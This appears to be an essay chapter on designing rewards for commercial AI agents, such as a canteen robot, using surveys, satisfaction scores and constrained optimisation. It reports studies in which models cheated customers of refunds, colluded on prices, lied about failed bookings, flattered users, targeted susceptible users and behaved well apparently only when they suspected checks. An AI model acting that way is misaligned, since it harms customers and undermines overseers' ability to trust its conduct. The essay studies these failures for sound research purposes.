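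The sham trades are a simple case of reward hacking by prompted models. Revenue ordinarily indicates that somebody wanted the product, but these trades raise revenue when nobody did. They also show that the exact choice of financial target matters. Selling coffee back and forth at the same price would gain the café robot nothing, but a robot rewarded for revenue would benefit from it.

### What the prompt asked for

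How much blame the models deserve depends partly on their instructions, and accounts of these differ. One version of the prompt told the model to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Li and colleagues describe an instruction to operate the business profitably that did not mention good or bad conduct. They checked 58 stored requests, 52 of which a program could read, and found no words related to deception or collusion. Different versions of the test may well have used different prompts.

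The prompt's wording affects how the refusals should be interpreted. A manager who tells a new employee to do whatever it takes has at least hinted that the usual rules are relaxed. If she only asks for a profitable shop, an employee who invents a refund policy has gone beyond her request. Even the stronger wording does not clearly permit fraud, and GPT-5.5 paid its refunds in a comparison where the prompt used that wording.

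The prompt did not describe the simulation as a game in which deception was acceptable. This weakens the defense some people make of the models, which compares the simulation to the board game Diplomacy, where honest people lie to each other because all the players have agreed that lying is part of the game. Plenty of people would presumably pay the refunds even if they knew the customers were imaginary, although a model that cheats only imaginary customers has not yet harmed anyone.

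Many of the models correctly identified their customers as simulated. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If it would have paid a real person, its refusal is weak evidence of how it would run a real shop. Petersson replied, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from real operation the way people can tell a video game from real life. A model that mistook a real shop for a test could cheat real customers for the same reason.

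Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look better than it is. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what penalties the designers might have programmed, and it turned down one price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rejected collusion because it valued ethics and integrity more than short-term gains. If Andon Labs is right about the difference, Opus 4.8's good conduct might not last in a business where nobody seemed to be checking.

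Opus 5 looked better in Anthropic's own tests than in the vending machine test. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported five days before Andon Labs published its results that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a standard audit does not have a model run a business for a year to maximise its bank balance.

### Few runs and one laboratory

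Simulating a year takes hours of computing, so most comparisons rest on a few runs. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 started every price-fixing agreement in its Arena competition with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but in only five runs. In a different set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose collusion, but it also did so more than twice as often per email.

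Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and colluded, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company tentatively suggests that the model avoided what was easiest to detect rather than what would do the most harm.

The studies are also not fully independent of each other. Petersson co-authored the original benchmark, *Robber Bots* and Li and colleagues' paper, and all three rely on simulations that his company runs. CoffeeBench is an exception, because researchers at Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG built it separately.

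None of these models learned from the bank balance, which is the most important limitation for the café. Given the same request and the same customers, one model could pay all the refunds and another none, so the request alone did not determine the outcome.

### Models trained to make sales

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University came closer to the café's situation in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), because they trained models on commercial success. In the sales part of their experiment, a language model wrote pitches from product descriptions. Another language model played customers who compared competing pitches and chose one. The researchers then trained the first model to write more like the winning pitches.

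Sales rose by 6.3% after this training, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, even though the models were instructed throughout to stay faithful to the product description. The training therefore made the models follow that instruction less closely, as one would expect if winning the sale was rewarded and accuracy was not. Li and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that optimising a model for competitive success can increase deception along with performance.

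This is the most direct evidence in this area that a commercial reward changes conduct, because El and Zou compared the same model before and after training. But the simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't discover that the pitch was false, demand a refund or shop elsewhere next time. The experiment also used fairly small models and rewarded them for being chosen by the customer, not for the margin on the sale. It supports the claim that rewarding immediate sales can teach a model to mislead people, but it can't show how far repeat business would have restrained the model.

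### An agent that was too generous

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment was called Project Vend, and the model had instructions to make a profit. Customers, mostly Anthropic employees, persuaded it to give them discount codes, and it gave some products away. It also bought metal cubes because customers wanted them, then sold them for less than it had paid. After about a month, the shop's worth had fallen from $1,000 to less than $800.

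According to Anthropic, the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests. The company suggested that reinforcement learning might eventually help by rewarding sound business decisions and discouraging sales at a loss. That would fix the losses, but it would also make the system more like the café robot, which is rewarded only for money.

A later trial in a newspaper's offices went wrong in a similar way, even though a second AI agent acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000 and ruined itself financially by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Customers in both trials got unusually good deals, so an owner who looked only at their satisfaction might have thought the agent was doing well.

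Unlike the simulation, these shops had customers who could remember how a machine treated them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The company watches them for misconduct such as scamming customers. If it also recorded which customers came back after being refused a refund, it could measure how refusals affect repeat business, an effect that the simulation's sales formula leaves out.

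### Klarna's customer service

In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, that handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when evaluating this work, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

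Nothing in Klarna's account suggests that anyone trained the assistant to reduce costs or told it to neglect customers. The financial measure influenced the managers who decided how much work to give it. A business can therefore have the café's problem even if its AI system has no financial reward, because people will expand, copy or replace the system according to how much it saves. Klarna had also looked at more than cost, reporting at launch that customers gave the assistant about the same ratings as its human staff.

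## Does adding a satisfaction score repair the reward?

Klarna's customer ratings did not prevent the fall in quality. A designer could give ratings a bigger role by adding them to the robot's reward, so that pressing someone to buy an unwanted pastry immediately reduces the reward. This should help most in the hospital canteen, where customers keep coming however the robot treats them, so their annoyance never affects the margin.

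### What ratings and complaints miss

Ratings come only from customers who answer. Suppose half of customers would give five stars and half would give two, an average of 3.5. If 40% of the happy customers answer and 10% of the unhappy ones do, the average of the ratings received is 4.4. A robot could raise the average further by asking only customers who are smiling.

A survey at the counter also misses customers who have stopped coming. In the café, customers the robot pressed had an average satisfaction of 0.4 and a 0.7 chance of returning. Suppose half of them mind the pressure (satisfaction 0.2, chance of returning 0.5) and half don't (0.6 and 0.9). Of 100 newcomers, about 36 make a fifth weekly visit, and nearly all of those are people who don't mind the pressure. The average satisfaction of these 36 is 0.57, so the score has risen from 0.4 even though the robot treats nobody better.

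Complaints come only from people who notice a problem and think it worth reporting. At the insurance company that Kerr described, overpaid customers often kept quiet. A robot rewarded for receiving few complaints could also make complaining harder.

Some harm becomes clear only after the customer has rated the service. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with 200 people who shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a very sharp television screen, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

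The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of a conversation, and another on ratings given after the outcome of the purchase was known. A language model played the customers during training and simulated the outcomes. Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 on average. Once they knew it, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

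According to Liang and colleagues, the difference arises because a customer who rates a service early has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence her prediction by exaggerating. The café could ask her about last week's coffee instead of today's, but the robot would then learn more slowly and would get no ratings from customers who had stopped coming.

### Hotel robots that ask for ratings

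In *How was your stay?*, Chung and Cakmak studied how well a robot can collect ratings, using Relay, a robot that delivers small items to hotel rooms. They first asked 60 people to imagine a good or bad hotel stay and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to answer various requests for feedback.

| Request for feedback | After a good stay | After a bad stay |
|---|---|---|
| Email after leaving | 3.43 | 3.73 |
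| Kiosk near the front desk | 2.77 | 3.73 |
| Robot near the front desk | 3.03 | 2.33 |
| Robot delivering to the room | 3.63 | 3.13 |

The kiosk appealed more to people with something to complain about, while both robots appealed more to contented guests. A hotel that replaced its kiosk with a robot might therefore see its ratings rise without improving anything. The evidence is weak, since only 30 people read each story and they were predicting their own behaviour. The paper also reports significance tests designed for paired answers, although each person read only one story.

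Two hotels then had the robot ask "How is your stay?" after each delivery and alert staff to any rating below three stars. Over four months, guests gave 1,707 ratings at one hotel and 709 at the other, and fewer than 3% of ratings at each hotel were below three stars. Both managers said the alerts helped them find two or three unhappy guests a month, but nobody knows how many other guests were unhappy and didn't say so.

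Chung and Cakmak conclude that the robot's surroundings, such as its location in the building, affected response rates more than its behaviour did. Their main test ran for three weeks in the kitchen of Savioke, the company that makes Relay. The robot had three ways of asking employees to rate their meals: standing still with a plain screen, adding a face, sounds and lights, or driving around. These behaviours made no significant difference to the response rate, but the type of meal and the week did. The robot stood in different places at breakfast and lunch, so the trial did not separate the effect of location from that of the meal, and the researchers suspect that Monday meetings also affected the response rate. A hotel that put its robot between the breakfast room and the lift collected about 43 answers a day, but when the researchers stayed into the afternoon, they saw almost no activity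 there.

An owner who compares scores from two months should therefore check whether anyone has moved the robot. When it drove around, 92% of the people in the kitchen noticed it, compared with fewer than 58% for the other behaviours. But one employee found it "pushy" and said it had followed them out, apparently to get them to take the survey.

### A robot that pleads for five stars

Suppose the canteen robot learns a third action, *coax*, in which it sells as hard as when it presses and then begs for five stars. Many people would probably give them out of kindness or to end the conversation. When asked why they would answer a robot, one of Chung and Cakmak's respondents wrote, "Because the robot needs a response."

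| | Attend | Press | Coax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| True satisfaction | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Survey score | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Margin + 10 × survey score | 13 | 10 | **15.5** |

Let the reward be the margin plus $w$ times the survey score. If the robot could only attend or press, any weight above 4 would make it attend, because $4 + 0.9w$ would then exceed $6 + 0.4w$. An owner might choose 10 to be safe. With coaxing available, however, the robot coaxes at every positive weight:

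$$(6 + 0.95w) - (6 + 0.4w) = 0.55w, \qquad (6 + 0.95w) - (4 + 0.9w) = 2 + 0.05w$$

The first difference is the advantage of coaxing over pressing, and the second is the advantage of coaxing over attending. Both grow with $w$, so an owner who responds to customers' unhappiness by giving the survey more weight strengthens the incentive to coax. A longer horizon doesn't weaken that incentive, because the nurses are equally likely to return after all three actions.

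The survey is exactly right about attending and pressing. If the owner had checked it on human staff who never begged for ratings, she would have found no errors.

If coaxing drove café customers away as often as pressing does, attending would collect more reward than coaxing in the long run at any weight. Attending could also collect more reward in the canteen if the pleading were less effective. For example, if coaxing got a survey score of 0.8, the robot would attend at any weight above 20.

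### Language models trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports similar behaviour in language models trained on simulated users' approval. In the setting closest to a service counter, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

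The team then examined what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. In simulated therapy conversations, 2% of users gave a good rating when the assistant encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The assistant learned to recognise these users from information it had about them and encouraged harmful wishes only in their conversations, while treating the rest properly. This would hardly show in an average score. If a robot lowered the true satisfaction of two customers in every hundred from 0.9 to 0.4, the average would fall by only 0.01, and if those two had been persuaded to give high ratings, the survey average would not fall at all.

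Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing in standard safety training, which did little to reduce it but made the models look better on standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped and stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

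All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote in the susceptible users' weaknesses. The experiments therefore show what training can find when such users exist, but not how many there are.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

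OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the flattery by weakening the main reward signal that had kept it in check. In its first note on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they shared a weakness with the reward they were meant to check.

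OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery in its release process and to block a release over it even when user trials look good. Other developers now measure it too. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, scored 70 to 85% lower for flattery than its predecessor. In 2026 Shapira, Benade and Procaccia at Harvard derived a correction to the reward itself that penalises unwarranted agreement. The same year, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that features that adapt an assistant to one user over many sessions can increase flattery. This is consistent with the targeting in Williams and colleagues' simulation, and it would matter for a café robot that recognises its regulars.

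### Managers who mistake the score for satisfaction

An owner could discover the coaxing by talking to the nurses, but whether she does depends partly on how she thinks about the score. Surrogation is the tendency of managers to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

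Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler introduced the term "surrogation" in 2012. In their experiments, managers tended to act as if the measures were the strategy, even when the choice that maximised a measure worked against the strategy. Tying pay to a measure strengthened this tendency. The tendency persisted after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when chasing the measure cost the managers money, so greed did not fully explain it. Pay strengthened the tendency less when it was tied to several measures instead of one.

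Choi, Hecht and Tayler later found that managers who had helped to select the strategy surrogated less, but just discussing it did not seem to have this effect. In 2021 Tayler and other colleagues found that managers can surrogate on a measure simply because it is reported to them, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. A café owner could therefore make the mistake just by looking at a dashboard every morning. Jeremiah Bentley found that people surrogated less when they could explain their decisions in writing.

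Surrogation matters for the canteen because coaxing scores 0.95 and attending scores 0.9. A manager who has forgotten what the score stands for would think the coaxing robot was better and might copy its settings to other canteens. OpenAI's decision to release its update looks similar, but its staff debated whether to trust the ratings over the testers' doubts, so they had not fully confused the ratings with satisfaction.

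### When a flawed second measure helps

The survey is still useful. The margin overrates pressing, and the survey corrects that error as long as the robot can't inflate its score. A second measure can help even if it is inaccurate, provided it goes wrong in different situations from the first.

The same applies to a third measure. Suppose the canteen also emails customers a survey the next day, when the robot is no longer in front of them, and customers who were coaxed then give their honest score of 0.4. If the reward uses the average of the two scores, coaxing gets 0.675 and attending still gets 0.9, so the robot attends at any weight above about 9. With the email score alone, it attends at any weight above 4. The counter survey is therefore worth keeping only if too few people answer the email for the robot to learn from it.

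*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a combined reward that Meta tried on its own chatbot. Users can mark an answer with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Hearts gave some indication of retention, as users whose share of hearted messages on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week.

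The team trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that were not directly trained to earn hearts, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the number users gave. The team then added the predicted hearts to a reward that already covered helpfulness and safety, and compared the results in a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version.

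| | No weight on hearts | Small weight (0.1) | Larger weight (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the larger weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every message, even to a user who was typing gibberish. At the smaller weight, goodbyes still nearly tripled and follow-up questions fell by about half, although Han and colleagues saw no such repetition and considered this weight a healthy balance.

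The trial supports giving approval a small weight alongside measures that the same trick would lower. It also shows that a strong past correlation is limited evidence, because the correlation of 0.95 came from chatbots that had not been trained to collect hearts. The helpfulness score was another model's prediction of human judgments, so the trial can't establish whether users were better off.

### Reading faces instead of asking

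A robot could avoid relying on people who answer surveys by watching how everyone reacts. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, proposes such a measure, the Social Reward Function. Software estimates which emotions a person's face and voice express, and the robot receives the reward

$$r = k_{\text{face}}\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{face}} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{\text{face}}) + k_{\text{voice}}\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{voice}} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{\text{voice}})$$

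where each $\mathbf{x}$ lists the estimated strength of emotions such as happiness and anger. The designer chooses $\mathbf{w}$, which sets how good or bad each emotion is, and $k$, which sets how much the face and the voice count. The robot gets a reward at every moment, so it can connect a frown with what it has just said.

The software identified emotions correctly in 69% of the test images of faces, but in only about a third of the voice recordings. Kingsford tested the whole function on 437 ten-second clips from online videos, each with a human judgment of how much a robot should be rewarded for causing such a scene. The correlation between the function's output and these judgments was 0.49, so it accounted for about a quarter of their variation. The function often mistook intense but neutral speech for anger or fear, so in a café it might penalise the robot for serving someone who is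 in a hurry. COVID restrictions prevented a trial with a robot.

Kingsford suggests that the approach might help with the general problem of proxy rewards, because people cooperate by reading each other's emotions from the outside. But Kingsford concedes that the function "is of course still a proxy" and warns that a robot might learn to surprise people continually or provoke nervous laughter, which the canteen robot could do while still selling pastries.

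The function could still be useful as a second measure, since it covers people who never answer surveys and could detect a grimace if a robot's pleading for stars annoys them. But Kingsford wants people not to know that the system is evaluating their reactions, so that they react naturally. Some respondents to Chung and Cakmak's survey were reluctant even to use a feedback kiosk where hotel staff might be watching.

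## How can several aims be combined in one objective?

Suppose the canteen's owner could measure satisfaction exactly, so the robot had nothing to gain from coaxing customers for stars. She would still have to decide how much money to give up for how much satisfaction. If the robot can only attend (margin 4, satisfaction 0.9) or press (margin 6, satisfaction 0.4), its policy comes down to one number, the share $p$ of visits on which it attends. The average margin $M$ and the average satisfaction $S$ per visit are then

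$$M = 6 - 2p, \qquad S = 0.4 + 0.5p$$

The nurses return whatever the robot does, so later visits don't affect the comparison.

### A weighted sum

The simplest way to combine the two aims is to add them, with a weight $w$ on satisfaction:

$$\text{maximise} \quad M + wS = 6 + 0.4w + (0.5w - 2)\,p$$

The owner has to choose $w$, the margin she would give up for one full point of satisfaction. As with an honest survey score, the robot presses everyone if $w$ is below 4 and attends to everyone if it is above 4. At exactly 4, every policy scores 7.6, so no weight makes the robot prefer a mixture. In a real canteen the switch would be more gradual, because some customers mind the pressure more than others.

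With a fixed weight, a change in prices can also lower satisfaction. A robot with a weight of 5 attends to everyone, but it would press everyone if pressing earned 9 a visit instead of 6.

According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), a weighted sum of rewards is in theory just a single reward, but it often works better in practice because designers find the parts easier to specify separately. The paper starts by estimating the weights from a dataset of human preferences, so the people who supplied those preferences determine how much each part counts relative to the others.

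### A floor

The owner can instead set a minimum level of satisfaction, θ, and let the robot earn what it can above it:

$$\text{maximise} \quad M \quad \text{subject to} \quad S \ge \theta$$

With a floor of 0.7, the robot has to attend on 60% of visits, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and its average margin is 4.8. Raising the floor to 0.71 would require attending on 62% of visits and lower the margin to 4.76. Each hundredth of a point added to the floor therefore lowers the margin by 0.04, a rate of 4 per full point. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the floor.

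The shadow price equals the weight at which the weighted sum switches. An owner who sets a floor chooses the amount of satisfaction and learns its price from the result, instead of choosing the price in advance as she would with a weight. If pressing began to earn 9, the robot would still attend on 60% of visits under the floor, but the shadow price would rise to 10.

An average floor still lets the robot press on 40% of visits. If the floor applied to each visit separately, the robot would always attend, and the margin would be 4. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to use a rule $u$ that scores a set of results $\mathbf{v}$. Designers can score the average result, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{v}])$, or average the scores of the separate results, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{v})]$. Both give the same policy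 when $u$ is a weighted sum, but they can give very different policies when it includes a floor. In the paper's example, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, but if she is fined for every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. An average floor would be unsuitable for allergens, because taking care with nine customers does not protect the tenth.

A floor on average satisfaction also lets high scores from easy customers offset poor treatment of others. Suppose a fifth of visits are simple collections that give a satisfaction of 0.9 however the robot behaves. The robot can then meet a floor of 0.7 by attending to the customer on only half of the remaining visits.

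The 60% policy requires the robot to treat identical customers differently, perhaps at random. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that deterministic policies can perform much worse than random ones when one objective must stay above a floor, but it also warns that random treatment is hard to get people to accept, since it raises questions of accountability and explanation. The robot could instead count visits and attend on three of every five. Its behaviour would then be predictable, but the customers it presses would be treated no better.

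### A strict order of priority

The third form ranks the aims. The robot first finds the policies with the highest satisfaction, then picks the most profitable of those:

$$\Pi_1 = \{\pi : S(\pi) \ge \max S - \varepsilon\}, \qquad \text{then maximise } M \text{ over } \Pi_1$$

The owner chooses the order of the aims and the tolerance ε, which is how far satisfaction may fall below its best possible level. If she puts satisfaction first and allows no tolerance, the robot always attends. If she put money first, it would always press. A tolerance of 0.2 lets satisfaction fall from 0.9 to 0.7, which gives the same policy as the floor.

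| What the owner chooses | Visits attended | Margin | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight below 4 | 0% | 6 | 0.4 |
| Weight above 4 | 100% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Average floor of 0.7 | 60% | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Floor of 0.7 on each visit | 100% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Satisfaction first, no tolerance | 100% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Satisfaction first, tolerance of 0.2 | 60% | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a priority order is useful when nobody knows what level is attainable. If a broken coffee machine lowered the satisfaction from attending to 0.65, the robot could not meet a minimum of 0.7. With satisfaction first and no tolerance, it would achieve the highest satisfaction it could, 0.65.

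The drawback of a strict order is that the smallest gain on the first aim outweighs any loss on the second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues tested agents that had to minimise a safety cost first and earn reward second. On a grid with unsafe squares, the safest agent earned no reward. In a simulated road junction, agents trained with every method they tried collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but still went on to improve on their second aim. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues consider this a graceful failure. A canteen owner might disagree if a robot that could not learn to please customers concentrated on selling to them.

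They prove that their algorithms converge to the right policy under certain conditions, but they don't prove that the agents are safe while learning. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that some earlier methods had no such proofs and sometimes never reached their goal state.

### The Lagrangian method

An ordinary learning algorithm needs one number to increase, so designers have to turn a floor into a reward. The usual way is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. For the canteen's floor of 0.7, the robot maximises

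$$M + \lambda\,(S - 0.7)$$

where the multiplier λ is never negative. While satisfaction is below the floor, the second term is a penalty. After each round of learning, the software adjusts the multiplier by the size of the shortfall:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(0.7 - S)\big)$$

η sets the size of each adjustment. Take η = 1, start λ at zero, and suppose the robot finds its best policy in every round. At first there is no penalty, so the robot presses everyone. Satisfaction is 0.4, which is 0.3 short of the target, so λ rises by 0.3. This repeats until λ reaches 4.2 after 14 rounds. Attending now scores higher, so the robot attends to everyone, satisfaction rises to 0.9, and λ falls by 0.2. Once λ drops below 4, the robot presses everyone again.

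From then on, λ stays around 4, the shadow price, although nobody gave the software that value. λ rises by 0.3 in each pressing round and falls by 0.2 in each attending round, so it can stay level only if three rounds in five are attending rounds, which is the 60% the floor requires.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why designers can't calculate the right λ once and keep it fixed. With λ fixed at 4, all the canteen policies tie, including the one that presses everyone and breaks the floor, so the penalty must be able to rise if the robot exploits it. The robot's behaviour may also swing between extremes while its long-run average is correct, so designers who stopped training in a pressing round would install a robot that presses everyone.

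No fixed combination of margin and satisfaction makes the 60% policy the single best policy, which bears on Sutton's hypothesis that one reward can serve any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright.

### A customer service agent with a limit on vouchers

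Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, used the Lagrangian method to train an agent at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The agent answers complaints about late, damaged or missing food and can offer a voucher. Their training method, Cost-aware Multi-turn Policy Optimization, reverses the arrangement in the canteen by making satisfaction the target and cost the constraint. The agent has to satisfy customers while giving vouchers in less than 30% of conversations.

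In the canteen, the equivalent would be to maximise satisfaction while keeping the average margin at 4.8 or more. The robot would again attend on 60% of visits, but the two versions differ in who benefits when margins rise. If cheaper beans added 0.4 to the margin on every visit, a robot with a satisfaction floor would still attend on 60% of visits, and the owner would keep the whole gain. A robot with a margin floor would attend on 80% of visits and raise satisfaction to 0.8.

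For each reply $t$ in a conversation, the Meituan agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{process},t} - \lambda \cdot [\text{voucher}]_t$$

The outcome part is the customer's satisfaction at the end. For the process part, a language model scores the reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of a list of service principles, and the software takes a weighted sum of the scores. The bracket is 1 if the agent issues a voucher and 0 otherwise.

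Gao and colleagues found that simple updates of λ often overshoot, as in the canteen. They used a PID controller, an engineering device that responds to the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the latest change in the excess.

Language models simulated the customers, with personalities drawn from real conversation logs, and rated the customers' satisfaction from 1 to 5. The table shows results for the harder of two sets of customers.

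| Model | Satisfaction | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted only | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| LongCat-Flash, prompted only | 2.18 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted only | 1.88 | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to imitate good conversations | 2.15 | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with the new method | 3.05 | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the new method | 2.74 | 30.8% |

The larger trained model stayed within the limit, and the smaller one slightly exceeded it, reaching 34.6% with the easier customers. LongCat-Flash gave a voucher in almost every conversation, yet its customers were less satisfied, so they evidently wanted more than money.

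Gao and colleagues also trained the smaller model with parts of the method removed. Without a penalty, it gave vouchers in 38.8% of conversations. With a fixed penalty, it gave them in 24.6%, and satisfaction fell to 2.52. With an adjustable penalty but no PID controller, the voucher rate was 34.5%.

Satisfaction was higher with the full method (2.74) than without a penalty (2.60), which is odd because a limit on spending cannot raise the highest satisfaction an agent could reach. Either the penalty happened to help the agent learn, or the difference is partly noise, since each test used 80 simulated customers and three runs.

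The voucher limit also applies regardless of who deserves compensation. If half the complaints warranted compensation, an agent that kept to 30% would have to refuse some valid ones. In one sample conversation, a simulated customer complained of dry food, refused to send a photograph and demanded a full refund. Gao and colleagues praise the agent for following procedure, but the customer gave it 2 out of 5. No real customers rated the agent in these tests.

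### Good rewards that combine badly

The sum of several sensible rewards may not be sensible. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert where only adults may drink alcohol. At the entrance, the robot gives a visitor a wristband, refuses to give one, or asks for identification. Later it works at the bar.

Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's apparent age is right two times in three. At the door, the robot loses 1 whenever it asks for identification. Staff check 1% of visitors, and the robot also loses 1 if they find it made a mistake. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

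With the door reward alone, the robot gives wristbands to people who look like adults. With the bar reward, it correctly serves only people with wristbands. With the sum of the two, it gives everyone a wristband, because that lets it sell more drinks later.

When a visitor looks under 18, the robot can expect to earn about 0.99 by handing over a wristband, because the wristband later leads to a drink sale worth 1 and staff have only about a 0.7% chance of catching a mistake. Refusing earns 0. Asking for identification costs 1 and leads to a sale only one time in three, for an expected loss of 0.67.

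The bar reward depends on a fact the robot can change at the door. Armstrong and O'Rourke's first repair replaces "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification", which the robot can estimate but can't change. Their second repair counts drinks only for the 1% whom staff have checked, again judging them by their real age. With either repair, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. It still judges age by appearance, so it serves the third of under-age visitors who look older.

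The canteen's floor on average satisfaction has a similar weakness if the robot also decides whom to serve. Even if satisfaction were measured perfectly, the robot could raise the average among those it serves by turning away people who are hard to please, without improving anyone's lunch.

### Who should set the weights?

Critics often object that combining rewards hides value judgements in the weights. According to Hayes and colleagues, an engineer usually guesses some weights, watches the resulting behaviour and adjusts the weights until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer thereby makes a decision that belonged to someone else, and may never see a better compromise. The resulting robot's choices are also hard to question. If asked why it broke a vase, the robot might report only that swerving would have lowered its expected reward by 3.451. A robot that kept its aims separate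 could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the risk of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percentage points, and its owner could say whether she agreed with that choice.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps the rewards separate during learning, reply that designers can often postpone choosing the weights. The software learns a set of policies, each best for some weighting of the aims, and people then choose among them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends this when the weights are unknown during learning, for instance because they depend on a future price of pollution. The canteen's owner, staff and nurses could use the table of margins and satisfaction to choose a policy without discussing a value for $w$.

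Some evidence suggests that trying several ways of weighing the aims helps. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of software that engages a vehicle-style clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results, while the second tried several ways of weighing speed against smoothness and found better policies. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can change its policy while in use. When it detects that a person is displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of what that person wants and switches to a policy that fits the new estimate.

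Showing people the options makes the judgement visible, but it doesn't determine who gets a say. If only the owner sees the table, she can still choose to pressure every customer.

### Can the robot compare one person's interests with another's?

A minimum on average satisfaction doesn't control how the robot spreads the pressure among customers. Suppose five nurses use the canteen equally often. The robot could attend to three of them every time and always press the other two, or it could attend to each nurse on three visits in five and press her or him on the other two. Average satisfaction is 0.7 in both cases.

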